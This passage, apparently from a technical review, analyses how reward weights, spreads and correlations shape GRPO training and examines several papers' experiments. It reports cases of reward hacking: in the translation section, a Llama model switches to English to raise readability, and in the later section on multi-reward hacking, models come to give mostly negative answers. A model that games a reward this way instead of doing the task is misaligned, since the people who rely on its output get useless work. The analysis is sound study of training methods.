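If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5 and each has a weight of 1, their total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 25} \approx 5.10$. Their correlations with the total are 1/5.10 ≈ 0.20 and 5/5.10 ≈ 0.98, so a rollout's advantage depends almost entirely on the second reward. Weighting the first reward five times as heavily as the second would give them equal influence, with both correlations at 0.71. Weights of 0.8 and 0.1 give correlations of 0.85 and 0.53, which favours the first reward much less than the eight-to-one ratio suggests.

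Dropping the division by $\sigma$ makes no difference here, because dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change their correlation with any other quantity. Ichihara and colleagues also prove this.

A high correlation with the advantage shows which rollouts the update favours, but it doesn't show that the policy learns anything from them. In one experiment in *MO-GRPO*, the policy chose among 50 actions, each with its own fixed average payoff, and received three rewards based on that payoff, with added noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. (The second reward also had a tenth of the first subtracted from it.) With groups of eight, GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all. The first reward's spread was almost all noise, which hid the useful differences in the other two. It wasn't pulling the policy towards different actions, because the same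 actions were best on average under all three rewards.

### When the rewards are correlated

Reward terms in language-model training are rarely independent. In the group of four rollouts from the mathematics example, one of the two correct responses was too long, while both wrong ones were under the limit. The theorem gives these correlations with the advantage:

| Term | Weight | Spread | Correlation with the advantage |
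|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Under limit | 0.1 | 0.43 | −0.50 |

Format and length have the same weight and the same spread, but their correlations have opposite signs. The length term itself contributes about 0.02 to the numerator, but its negative covariance with correctness subtracts 0.10. So in this group the update favours longer responses on balance, even though the designer set a bonus for short ones.

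For two rewards, the first reward's correlation with the advantage is negative when the correlation between the rewards is below $-w_1\sigma_1/(w_2\sigma_2)$. With equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, that threshold is −0.2. The first reward's correlation with the advantage is then −0.33 if the rewards have a correlation of −0.5, and 0.63 if they have a correlation of +0.5, even though its weight is the same.

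Whether correlation between rewards needs correcting depends on what the weights are meant to express. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that if the weights apply to the raw rewards, the target is the weighted sum of their averages, and correlation needs no correction. A designer who values correctness eight times as much as brevity should accept longer responses when those are the correct ones. But if a weight of 0.3 on length is meant to reward only what length adds beyond accuracy, correlated terms count their shared part more than once. In the tool-calling task that Olaleye and colleagues studied, the format and length rewards were zero whenever accuracy was not positive, so the terms were correlated by design. After all the rewards were put on the same scale, the overlap between terms made up 34% of the variance of the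 weighted sum with two rewards and 57% with four.

The method removes the overlap between rewards before adding the terms, which can fail badly when two rewards are nearly identical. In a mathematics run with weights of 1.0 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, the correction turned the format weight negative, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

Correlation also changes the size of the whole update. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) observe in *CorrGRPO* that GRPO divides by a standard deviation, $\sigma$, whose square is the sum of every variance and covariance among the weighted terms. When terms rise and fall together, $\sigma$ grows and every advantage in the group shrinks. Terms with large spreads dominate the sum. In an example with three rewards, two of them correlated at 0.98, the third supplied 91% of the total. Hu and colleagues build the divisor from correlations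 instead, so that scale no longer affects it. This changes the size of each group's update, but the numerator stays the same, so the third reward would still determine which rollouts have high advantages.

### An experiment with English and Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues tested the effect of unequal spreads on machine translation. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each (Qwen, Llama and the Japanese model Sarashina) to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with groups of eight and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The total reward was the plain sum of two automatic scores. BLEURT, a learned metric, measures the translation's accuracy, and jReadability measures how easy it is to read.

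The readability score varied more than BLEURT throughout training. Depending on the subject area, its standard deviation on the test texts was 2.2 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT. These ratios also reflect differences between texts, so they are only a rough guide to the spread among responses to the same text. If the ratio were three and the two scores were independent, the correlation with the advantage would be 0.95 for readability and 0.32 for BLEURT.

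Besides GRPO, the experiment included Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by $\sigma$, and MO-GRPO, which divides each reward by its own standard deviation in the group before adding the rewards up. *GDPO* (2026) does the same. As an independent check, GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's translations with the untrained model's.

| Model | Training | BLEURT | jReadability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
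| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.73 | 68.4% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.67 | 0.66 | 69.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
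| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy in all three models. The shift was most extreme in Llama, which learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it produced a shorter, simpler sentence in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. The model trained with MO-GRPO wrote in Japanese and scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 for accuracy.

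Ichihara and colleagues call this reward hacking, and the English output is useless as a translation. But GRPO did maximise the sum it was given. For Llama, the two columns add up to 1.50 for GRPO and 1.35 for MO-GRPO, and GRPO also has the highest sum for the other two models. Writing in the wrong language lowered the BLEURT score by only 0.12, and the gain in jReadability was larger than that. A plain sum of these two scores did not represent what the researchers wanted well, and a better optimiser would probably have made the results worse.

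An experiment with English and Chinese supports this reading. Its readability score, TRank, had a standard deviation more than ten times that of BLEURT in the subject areas with reported values. After GRPO training, 68.7% of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before. When the researchers added a large penalty for non-Chinese output, the share fell to 1.2% and the GRPO-trained model's win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0% with the same penalty. Repairing the faulty reward helped GRPO far more than it helped MO-GRPO, which had kept non-Chinese output to 5.6% without the penalty.

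Dr. GRPO uses the same sum of rewards as GRPO, with the same relative spreads, yet it damaged the Japanese translations less. This is probably because the standard deviations were well below 1, so GRPO's division made the advantages several times larger while leaving the KL penalty unchanged. Dr. GRPO would then have been moving in the same direction, but the KL penalty would have restrained it more. For Chinese, where the total reward varied more, Dr. GRPO on Llama did as badly as GRPO.

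The effect was weaker in larger models. GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen without lowering BLEURT, but it lowered BLEURT by 0.02 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A single automatic judge produced all the win rates, and nobody checked them against human readers' judgments.

Equal influence isn't always useful either. In a third experiment, on following instructions, one reward was a learned quality score that tends to favour long answers, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. GRPO raised Qwen's quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, barely different from the untrained model. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the correct outcome for conflicting rewards. If the untrained model already had the balance the designer wanted, they are right, but there was little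 reason to train it.

### When every rollout is correct

GRPO's division can't change which rollouts in a group rank highest. What it can do is remove a weight altogether in groups where all but one of the terms are tied. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LEAD*, derive this for correctness and length. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct. The total reward of rollout $i$ is then $w_c + w_\ell r_{\ell,i}$, where $r_{\ell,i}$ is its length reward. The group's mean is $w_c + w_\ell \mu_\ell$ and its standard deviation is $w_\ell \sigma_\ell$, so

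$$A_i = \frac{(w_c + w_\ell r_{\ell,i}) - (w_c + w_\ell \mu_\ell)}{w_\ell\sigma_\ell} = \frac{r_{\ell,i} - \mu_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

The correctness weight cancels in the subtraction and the length weight cancels in the division. Any positive weight on length gives the same advantages. Here is a group of four correct rollouts, with a weight of 1 on correctness and either 0.5 or 0.01 on length:

| Length reward | Total at 0.5 | Total at 0.01 | GRPO advantage at either weight | Undivided, at 0.5 | Undivided, at 0.01 |
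|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.010 | 1.26 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.008 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 1.20 | 1.004 | −0.63 | −0.10 | −0.002 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 1.002 | −1.26 | −0.20 | −0.004 |

A designer who chose a weight of 0.01 presumably meant length to be a tie-breaker. In this group it does break the tie, but it affects the update as strongly as correctness would in a group split between right and wrong answers. The small constant that implementations add to $\sigma$ hardly reduces this effect. With the constant of 0.0001 that Olaleye and colleagues used, the advantages at a weight of 0.01 are only 3% smaller than in the table. Even at a weight of 0.0001, they keep about a quarter of their full size.

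Suppose the fourth rollout is wrong and everything else stays the same. At a weight of 0.01, the advantages of the rollouts with length rewards of 1.0 and 0.4 differ by 0.014, compared with 1.90 in the tied group. One wrong answer among four reduces the effect of the same difference in length reward by a factor of about 140.

The same cancellation happens when every rollout is wrong, and the update then teaches the policy to prefer short wrong answers to long wrong ones. Groups that are all correct or all wrong are common. If each response is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, a group of $G$ ties with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. Bay and Yearick applied this formula to measured solve rates on Big-Math, a set of about 216,000 problems, and found that 44% of groups of eight would tie. With correctness as the only reward, those groups contribute nothing to the update.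 Adding a length term, even with a tiny weight, would give them full-sized advantages that depend only on length.

Without the division, the advantage is the total minus the group's mean. In the last two columns of the table, a weight of 0.5 gives a signal fifty times as large as a weight of 0.01, as the designer would expect. Dropping the division restores the weight's effect in a tied group, but a term with a large spread can still dominate a mixed one.

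Dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, also changes which prompts count most. For a single right-or-wrong reward, Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update on a prompt equals $\sigma$ times the difference between the average direction of the correct rollouts and that of the incorrect ones, and that without the division the factor is $\sigma^2$. A group with one success in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.5 for an even split. If the differences in direction are equally large, the harder prompt gets 66% of the even split's update under GRPO and 44% without the division. Dropping the division also shrinks advantages overall, by nearly a factor of three in a group with one success in eight, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A developer who drops it and keeps the same $\beta$ therefore in effect strengthens the KL penalty.

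Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, prove that under mild conditions, dividing by the standard deviation speeds up convergence by adapting the step size to each prompt, though their tests at 7 billion parameters found no statistically clear difference between normalisation schemes. But *RAGEN-2* proves that dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies random noise in the reward. If four correct responses differ only trivially in length, GRPO scales those differences up to the size of large ones.

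A compromise is to subtract each group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The *TRL documentation*, for Hugging Face's widely used training library, lists this as an option. If the batch's standard deviation were 0.4, the top rollout in the tied group would have an advantage of 0.5 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.01 at a weight of 0.01, so the advantages would have the same ratio as the weights.

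*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), on training models to recommend items, describes a similar problem with a single reward. Each recommended item scored the fraction of human responders who had named it. With a group-level divisor, if only one list in a group hit an item, that list got the same advantage whether one responder in forty or all forty had named the item. One run with a 3-billion-parameter model diverged, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. With a batch-level divisor, the reward kept improving. A different model trained normally with the group-level divisor once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, so the divergence is a worst case.

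### Spread and the speed of learning

The covariance formula describes a single step. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, extend the argument to a whole training run with one reward. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\left(\text{average reward variance on the initial policy}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

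Halving the spread cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this minimum by about 59%. Razin and colleagues prove the minimum by showing that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient. The gradient therefore can't grow quickly, and the policy stays in the flat region for a long time. The proof assumes exact gradients and tiny steps.

Although low variance guarantees slow learning, high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning, as the noisy judge showed. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on training models that reason about images and text, proves that the expected gain from one step is at least proportional to the reward's variance, but it assumes that the squared length of the gradient is too. That assumption fails when the reward's spread is mostly noise.

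A second theorem by Razin and colleagues shows that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still produce arbitrarily slow learning, because it may give nearly equal rewards to all the responses the policy is likely to write. They tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a strong existing reward model as the true reward and trained five imperfect reward models to imitate its preferences. They also made a sixth that ranked responses exactly as the true reward did, but with smaller gaps between their rewards. They normalised all the rewards to a common scale before training the policy.

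| Reward used for training | Variance on the initial policy | Accuracy on the initial policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Five imperfect models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True rankings, squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, the variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the imperfect models can lose this advantage as the policy learns to exploit their mistakes. The correlations come from only six reward models, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact figures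 are not very reliable.

These results concern a single reward. A weighted sum of rewards can have a large variance even when one of its terms has almost none, and the theorem then places no useful limit on the run as a whole. The low-variance term's contribution to the gradient is still limited by its weight times its spread, and that term may improve only because it is correlated with a stronger one.

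A reward's spread also depends on the policy being trained. Razin and colleagues prove that training can be much faster with one reward for one initial policy and with a different reward for another, even when both policies start with the same average true reward. When they trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that raised the true reward most differed between language models. A weight that gives a format reward a sensible amount of influence on one language model can therefore be far too large or too small for another whose responses vary more or less in their formatting.

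## How does rescaling rewards from an evaluation before training work?

A reward's influence on training depends on the model as well as on the weight, so it makes sense to measure each reward on the model before fixing the coefficients. In *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training*, Gupta and Gupta (2025) do this with a single evaluation. They run the initial policy on a set of puzzles, average each reward, and choose scale factors that make the averages equal before the weights are applied. The factors stay fixed throughout training.

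One experiment tested this rescaling on small models that solve logic puzzles. The first reward was for getting the puzzle right, and the second was for filling in the answers in the same order as a solving program.

### The calibration pass

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the fine-tuned model and let it solve a validation set, a set of puzzles that it didn't train on.
2. Average each reward over those puzzles. Call the averages $\bar r_{\text{solve}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{order}}$.
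3. Choose a mixture weight $\alpha$ for solving, which leaves $1-\alpha$ for order, and divide each weight by the average of its reward.
4. Train with GRPO on the resulting sum, without changing the coefficients again:

$$R = \frac{\alpha}{\bar r_{\text{solve}}}\, r_{\text{solve}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{\bar r_{\text{order}}}\, r_{\text{order}}.$$

The scale factor of each reward is therefore one divided by its average on the initial policy. Suppose the model solves 27.9% of the validation puzzles, its average order reward is 0.365, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The coefficients are then 0.75/0.279 ≈ 2.69 for solving and 0.25/0.365 ≈ 0.68 for order. On the initial policy, the first term averages 0.75 and the second 0.25, so the total averages 1. The same is true for any two rewards with positive averages, whatever their units.

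Gupta and Gupta use the word "bootstrapped" because the model's own scores set the scale for its later training. The word is a little misleading, since the bootstrap in statistics estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and Gupta and Gupta don't resample anything.

The averages are estimates, and their uncertainty carries over to the coefficients. Gupta and Gupta list a validation size of 512 for the Sudoku model. With 512 puzzles and a true solve rate of 27.9%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points, or 7% of its value, which is too small to matter. If the model solved only 2% of the puzzles, the standard error would be 31% of the value, and two calibration passes could easily give quite different coefficients. If it solved none, the procedure would divide by zero.

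The way the model generates responses in the calibration pass also matters. GRPO trains on sampled rollouts, which are usually more varied than responses from greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely token. Gupta and Gupta used greedy decoding for their test results but don't specify which method they used for calibration. Suppose the solve term were scaled to average 0.5 on greedy responses. If the model solved 27.9% of puzzles with greedy decoding and only 20% when sampling, the term would average 0.36 at the start of training.

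### The Sudoku experiment

The first version of the paper, from December 2025, is about Sudoku. The puzzles come from *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024), in which Shah, Dikkala and colleagues trained a small transformer to write out the missing cells one at a time. A model trained on cells in random order solved about 1% of puzzles completely, while one trained on the order in which a solving program fills the grid, starting with the easy cells, solved 87%.

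Gupta and Gupta wanted to know whether a reward could teach the solver's order to a model that had only seen random orders. They trained a GPT-2-style model with 8 layers on randomly ordered solutions, then used GRPO with 8 rollouts per puzzle and a KL coefficient of 0.01. The first reward was the fraction of missing cells that the model filled in correctly. The second compared the position of each correct cell in the model's answer with its position in the solver's:

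$$r_{\text{order}} = \sum_{\text{correct cells}} \frac{1}{1 + |\text{solver's position} - \text{model's position}|}.$$

A correct cell that the solver fills fifth and the model fills seventh therefore earns 1/3. The results on held-out puzzles were:

| Training | Weight on order | Cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order, no RL | – | 0.282 |
| Random order, then GRPO | 0% | 0.438 |
| | 25% | 0.496 |
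| | 50% | 0.465 |
| | 75% | 0.378 |
| | 100% | 0.262 |
| Solver's order, no RL | – | 0.520 |

Two of the three mixtures beat the run that rewarded only cell accuracy. The best one closed 90% of the gap between the two models trained without RL. Rewarding order alone made the model slightly worse, even though only correct cells counted toward the order reward.

These models were much weaker than the ones in the earlier work. Shah and colleagues reported a cell accuracy of about 52% after training on random orders and 94% after training on the solver's order, with an architecture of nearly the same size. So even the best model after RL was slightly less accurate than their model trained on random orders without RL. Gupta and Gupta probably trained their starting model for less time. The weaker starting model doesn't make the comparison between mixtures unfair, since all the runs started from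 it, but the order reward might help a well-trained model less.

Gupta and Gupta say that without rescaling, order rewards can be many times smaller than cell-accuracy rewards, and that cell accuracy would then dominate whatever the weights. They don't show a run without rescaling, and the published formula suggests the opposite. Suppose a puzzle has 50 empty cells, the model gets 28.2% of them right, and it fills them in a random order. Each of the roughly 14 correct cells then adds about 0.12 on average to the order reward, for a total of about 1.7, six times the cell-accuracy reward of 0.282. The order reward would be smaller only if the code also divided this sum by the number of cells, which would reduce it to about 0.035.

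A factor of 50 like this is easy to miss, and the calibration pass corrects for it well because dividing by the average gives practically the same reward whether the code sums the cells or averages them. A developer who skipped calibration and applied weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to the summed version would give order about six times as much weight, relative to cell accuracy, as it had in the best run.

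### The Zebra-puzzle experiment

The 2026 revision of *Bootstrapped Mixed Rewards for RL Post-Training* replaces Sudoku with Zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house, who drinks what and so on. The model is again a small GPT-2-style transformer trained on randomly ordered solutions, and GRPO again uses 8 rollouts per puzzle. The main reward is now 1 if the whole puzzle is right and 0 otherwise. The second reward still increases as the model's order gets closer to the solver's.

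| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.279 |
| GRPO, task reward only | 0.326 |
| GRPO, mixtures of task and order rewards | 0.352 to 0.363 |

Adding the order reward therefore raised accuracy by about three percentage points over the task reward alone. Surprisingly, the weight of the order reward hardly mattered. A weight of 1% did as well as 25%.

Neither version of the paper gives error bars, so it's hard to know how seriously to take these differences. The Zebra puzzles also come from Shah and colleagues, whose test set has 15,000 puzzles in sixteen sizes. Gupta and Gupta kept only the smallest puzzles, which have nine values to fill in. If all sizes were equally common, that would leave about 940 test puzzles, and an accuracy of around 0.36 would have a standard error of about 0.016. The mixtures differ by at most 0.011, which is less than one standard error, and the gap of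 0.026 between the task-only run and the lowest mixture is less than two. Comparing the runs puzzle by puzzle could be more precise, because all the models were tested on the same puzzles. But none of this accounts for random variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating them.

Neither version includes a run without rescaling, either, so the experiments don't test the calibration itself. Once the averages are known, every rescaled mixture is equivalent to an unrescaled mixture with different weights. With averages of 0.279 and 0.365, rescaled weights of 75% and 25% give coefficients in a ratio of 3.9 to 1, as do raw weights of about 80% and 20%. The coefficients also differ in overall size, but GRPO removes that difference when it divides by the standard deviation. Calibration therefore can't find a trade-off that a search over raw weights would miss, but it might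 shorten the search by putting sensible settings near round numbers like 50% and 25%. Comparing rescaled and raw rewards at the same few weights would test this, preferably on several pairs of rewards with very different units.

### Are the weights interpretable after rescaling?

Gupta and Gupta present the rescaled weights as interpretable, because each term starts out with its intended share of the total reward. There is a sense in which this is right. The average total is

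$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{solve}}]}{\bar r_{\text{solve}}} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{order}}]}{\bar r_{\text{order}}},$$

so the weights are an exchange rate between proportional improvements. With equal weights, raising the solve rate by a tenth of its starting value is worth the same as raising the average order reward by a tenth of its starting value. A designer can understand this and decide whether it's a good trade. It does depend on the starting model, though. With equal weights, a solved puzzle is worth 1.79 if the initial solve rate is 27.9% and only 0.83 if it is 60%.

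A term's share of the average reward is a poor guide to how strongly it affects training. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training general-purpose agents, shows in its derivation that each term enters GRPO's advantage only through its deviation from its own group mean. The calibration pass therefore equalises the averages, which the update then subtracts.

In the extreme case, where every response earned the format reward, that reward would make up half of the average total after calibration with equal weights, but removing it would not change the advantages. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves that this holds for any auxiliary reward that has settled at a constant value.

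What matters is the spread of each term after rescaling. Neither version of the paper reports the spreads or the averages, but a rough calculation for the Zebra puzzles is possible. Assume that the policy solves each puzzle with probability 0.279. Assume also that it fills in the nine values in a random order, that its order reward is the average of the formula above over all nine, right or wrong, and that order is unrelated to success. These assumptions give:

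| | Solve | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.279 | 0.365 |
| Standard deviation | 0.449 | 0.089 |
| Standard deviation after dividing by the average | 1.61 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with the advantage at equal weights | 0.99 | 0.15 |

With equal weights, the solve term would have more than six times the spread of the order term and, if training can shift both equally well, more than six times the influence. The order reward would need a weight of about 87% to have equal influence. Without rescaling, the ratio of the spreads would be 5.0, so on these assumptions, rescaling makes the two terms slightly less equal.

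The reason is that success on a hard puzzle is all or nothing, while a random order nearly always earns a middling reward. For any reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation after dividing by the average is

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

This spread is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 7 at 2%, and 0.23 at 95%. With equal weights, calibration would therefore give a reward with a 2% success rate about thirty times the spread of one with a 95% success rate. A designer might want this, and *CompoWorld* deliberately gives more weight to requirements that the policy often fails, but the difference isn't apparent from a weight of 50% on each reward.

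Puzzles vary in difficulty, but the calculation treats them all as equally hard. GRPO compares rollouts on the same puzzle, so the relevant spread is within each puzzle's group of rollouts. Suppose the policy solves the harder 60% of puzzles 5% of the time and the rest 62% of the time. The overall solve rate is still about 27.9%, but the solve term would have about three times the spread of the order term on a harder puzzle and seven times on an easier one. If only correct values could earn the order reward, as in the Sudoku version, the order reward would vary more and these ratios would be smaller.

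For the Sudoku puzzles, the imbalance probably goes the other way. If there are again 50 empty cells, each correct with probability 0.282 independently of the others, and the order is random, the standard deviation after dividing by the averages is about 0.23 for cell accuracy and 0.42 for order. The order reward varies more because it depends on where the correct cells come in the sequence as well as how many there are. In practice, a mistake in one cell makes later mistakes more likely, which increases both spreads, but the order reward still varies more as long as the order stays random.

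So a 50:50 mixture, calibrated in the same way, would give order nearly twice the spread of the main reward in one experiment and less than a sixth of it in the other. If that is right, the two sets of results aren't comparable at the same weight. It might also help explain why a 75% weight on order did so badly in Sudoku, since the order term would then have between five and six times the spread of cell accuracy.

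Calibrating by the average therefore still lets high-variance terms dominate the sum. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, also points out this risk. In the summarisation work described at the beginning, Li, Xu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation instead.

A policy can increase a weighted sum of two rewards, rescaled or not, while raising only one of them, so Gupta and Gupta are wrong to claim that it must raise both to increase the rescaled sum. With equal weights, a policy that doubled its solve rate and halved its average order reward would raise the average total from 1 to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. They also argue that fixed scales prevent implicit reweighting of the terms during training, though they concede in the revised version that the scales may become miscalibrated as the policy changes.

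### Why did a 1% weight do as well as a 25% weight?

In the Zebra experiment, cutting the weight on order from 25% to 1% reduces its coefficient relative to the solve term's by a factor of 33, so one would expect it to remove most of the benefit. The differences may be noise, or a very small signal about order may be enough. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation could also produce this result, but Gupta and Gupta didn't test this last explanation.

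When no rollout in a group solves the puzzle, the order reward is the only thing that distinguishes them, and the division cancels its weight. Two failed rollouts then get the same advantages at 1% as at 25%. Using the averages and spreads from the rough calculation, we can compare this with a group in which one of the eight rollouts succeeds. The table gives the difference in advantage between two failed rollouts whose order rewards are two standard deviations apart:

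| Group of eight | Order weight 25% | Order weight 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None solved | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One solved | 0.14 | 0.004 |

In the second group, the solved rollout is ahead of the failed ones by about 3, so the order reward has little effect even at a weight of 25%. The two settings would therefore train the policy in nearly the same way, mostly rewarding solving the puzzle in groups with both successes and failures, and rewarding order at full strength in groups where every rollout fails.

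This could also explain why the mixtures beat the task reward alone, which provides no signal when every rollout in a group fails. The size of this effect depends on how often that happens. If the policy had a 27.9% chance of solving each puzzle, only 7% of groups would be tied on the solve reward. With the mix of hard and easier puzzles above, about 41% would be tied, nearly all because every rollout failed.

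Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, describe the same cancellation when a group receives none of the main reward, and conclude that no single weight is safe for a set of prompts that includes hard ones. In one experiment on mathematics problems, they gave correctness a weight of 0.9 and added a second reward, with a weight of 0.1, for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. They measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer in four attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached when trained on correctness alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.040, compared with 0.481 when trained on correctness alone, and almost all of its answers were negative.

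The smaller model was presumably worse at the problems, so more of its groups would have had no correct answer, which fits the explanation. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to as little as 0.1 delayed the model's collapse but didn't prevent it. This also fits, if the weight disappears in some groups but not in others.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* shows that a second reward can take over even without the division. With equal weights, both models also collapsed under Dr. GRPO, which leaves the division out. The paper doesn't report a Dr. GRPO run with a small weight on the second reward, where the division should matter most.

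It isn't certain that the division took place for the Zebra puzzles. Gupta and Gupta cite the original GRPO method, which includes it, but they don't write out the advantage formula they used, and some software makes the division optional. Hugging Face's training library, for example, divides by default, but setting `scale_rewards=False` turns this off.

Repeating the runs with order weights of 0%, 1% and 25%, several times each, without dividing by the group's standard deviation would test whether the division explains the result by cancelling the weight. In a group where every rollout fails, the standard deviation of the advantages would then be about 0.06 at a weight of 25% and 0.002 at 1%, instead of 1 in both cases. If the cancellation explains the result, accuracy at 1% should fall to about the level of the task-only run. If accuracy stays as high as before, either a weak order reward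 is enough or the original differences were noise.

Turning off the division also changes the size of the updates and the balance with the KL penalty. A cleaner variant would keep the division but skip any group whose rollouts all succeed or all fail. A 1% weight on order could then hardly influence the policy, and a model trained with it should do no better than one trained on the task reward alone.

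## Which statistic should each reward be divided by?

Gupta and Gupta divided each reward by its average on the initial policy. The same calibration pass could also supply the standard deviation, the range, or each response's rank among the others. The choice affects what a weight means and how strongly each reward influences the policy.

A small example shows the differences. Suppose the initial policy writes four responses to an easy problem and four to a hard one. A program checks whether each response is correct, and a reward model (a network trained on human judgments) scores how clearly it is written.

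| | Correct | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 3, 4, 5, 4 |
| Hard problem | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −4, −3, −2, −3 |

The two rewards are uncorrelated within each problem, so with equal weights a reward's influence on the advantage depends only on its spread after rescaling:

| Divide by | Divisor, correct | Divisor, clarity | Spread, correct | Spread, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
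| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.41 |
| Standard deviation of all eight | 0.5 | 3.57 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Range of all eight | 1 | 9 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| (Replace by rank within the problem) | – | – | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation within a problem | 0.43 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If each reward is divided by its **mean**, its weight sets how much a proportional improvement in that reward counts. This only makes sense if the reward has a true zero, as a token count does. Adding 10 to every clarity score wouldn't change which responses are clearer, but it would raise the mean from 0.5 to 10.5 and make the scale factor 21 times smaller. Subtracting 1 instead would make the mean −0.5 and the scale factor −2, so training would make unclear responses more likely.

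A reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Developers usually fit these models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ as $\mathrm{sigmoid}(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\mathrm{sigmoid}(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out that adding any number to all the scores for a prompt, even a different number for each prompt, leaves the fit unchanged.

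The mean of a reward model's scores can vary much more between random seeds than their standard deviation does. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with four seeds at each of three sizes. At 2.8 billion parameters, the mean score on the validation data averaged 0.93 over the four seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.39 between them. Four positive numbers with that average can't have a standard deviation above 1.85, so at least one model must have had a negative mean. Dividing that model's reward by its mean would have reversed the reward. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.36 and varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.21.

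If each reward is divided by its **standard deviation** and the weights are equal, raising one reward by one standard deviation adds as much to the total as raising another by one. Adding a constant to a reward does not change the divisor. The method fails when a reward hardly varies, because dividing by a number close to zero turns trivial differences into large ones.

If each reward is divided by its **range**, its weight is the amount the combined reward changes when that reward goes from its worst observed value to its best. Adding a constant to a reward again has no effect, but a single outlier can greatly increase the range. If the reward model had scored the clearest response 50 instead of 5, the range would have been 54 and all the other differences in clarity would have counted for a sixth as much. The measured range also grows with sample size. For normally distributed scores, it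 averages about 2.8 standard deviations in a sample of 8 and 6.1 in a sample of 500. Neither problem arises if the scoring rule fixes the range in advance. For example, a 0-or-1 reward has a range of 1 whatever the policy does, so it needs no calibration pass.

### Ranks instead of scores

The quantile method replaces each score with its rank among the initial policy's responses to the same prompt. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define this rank as the chance of beating a random response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win:

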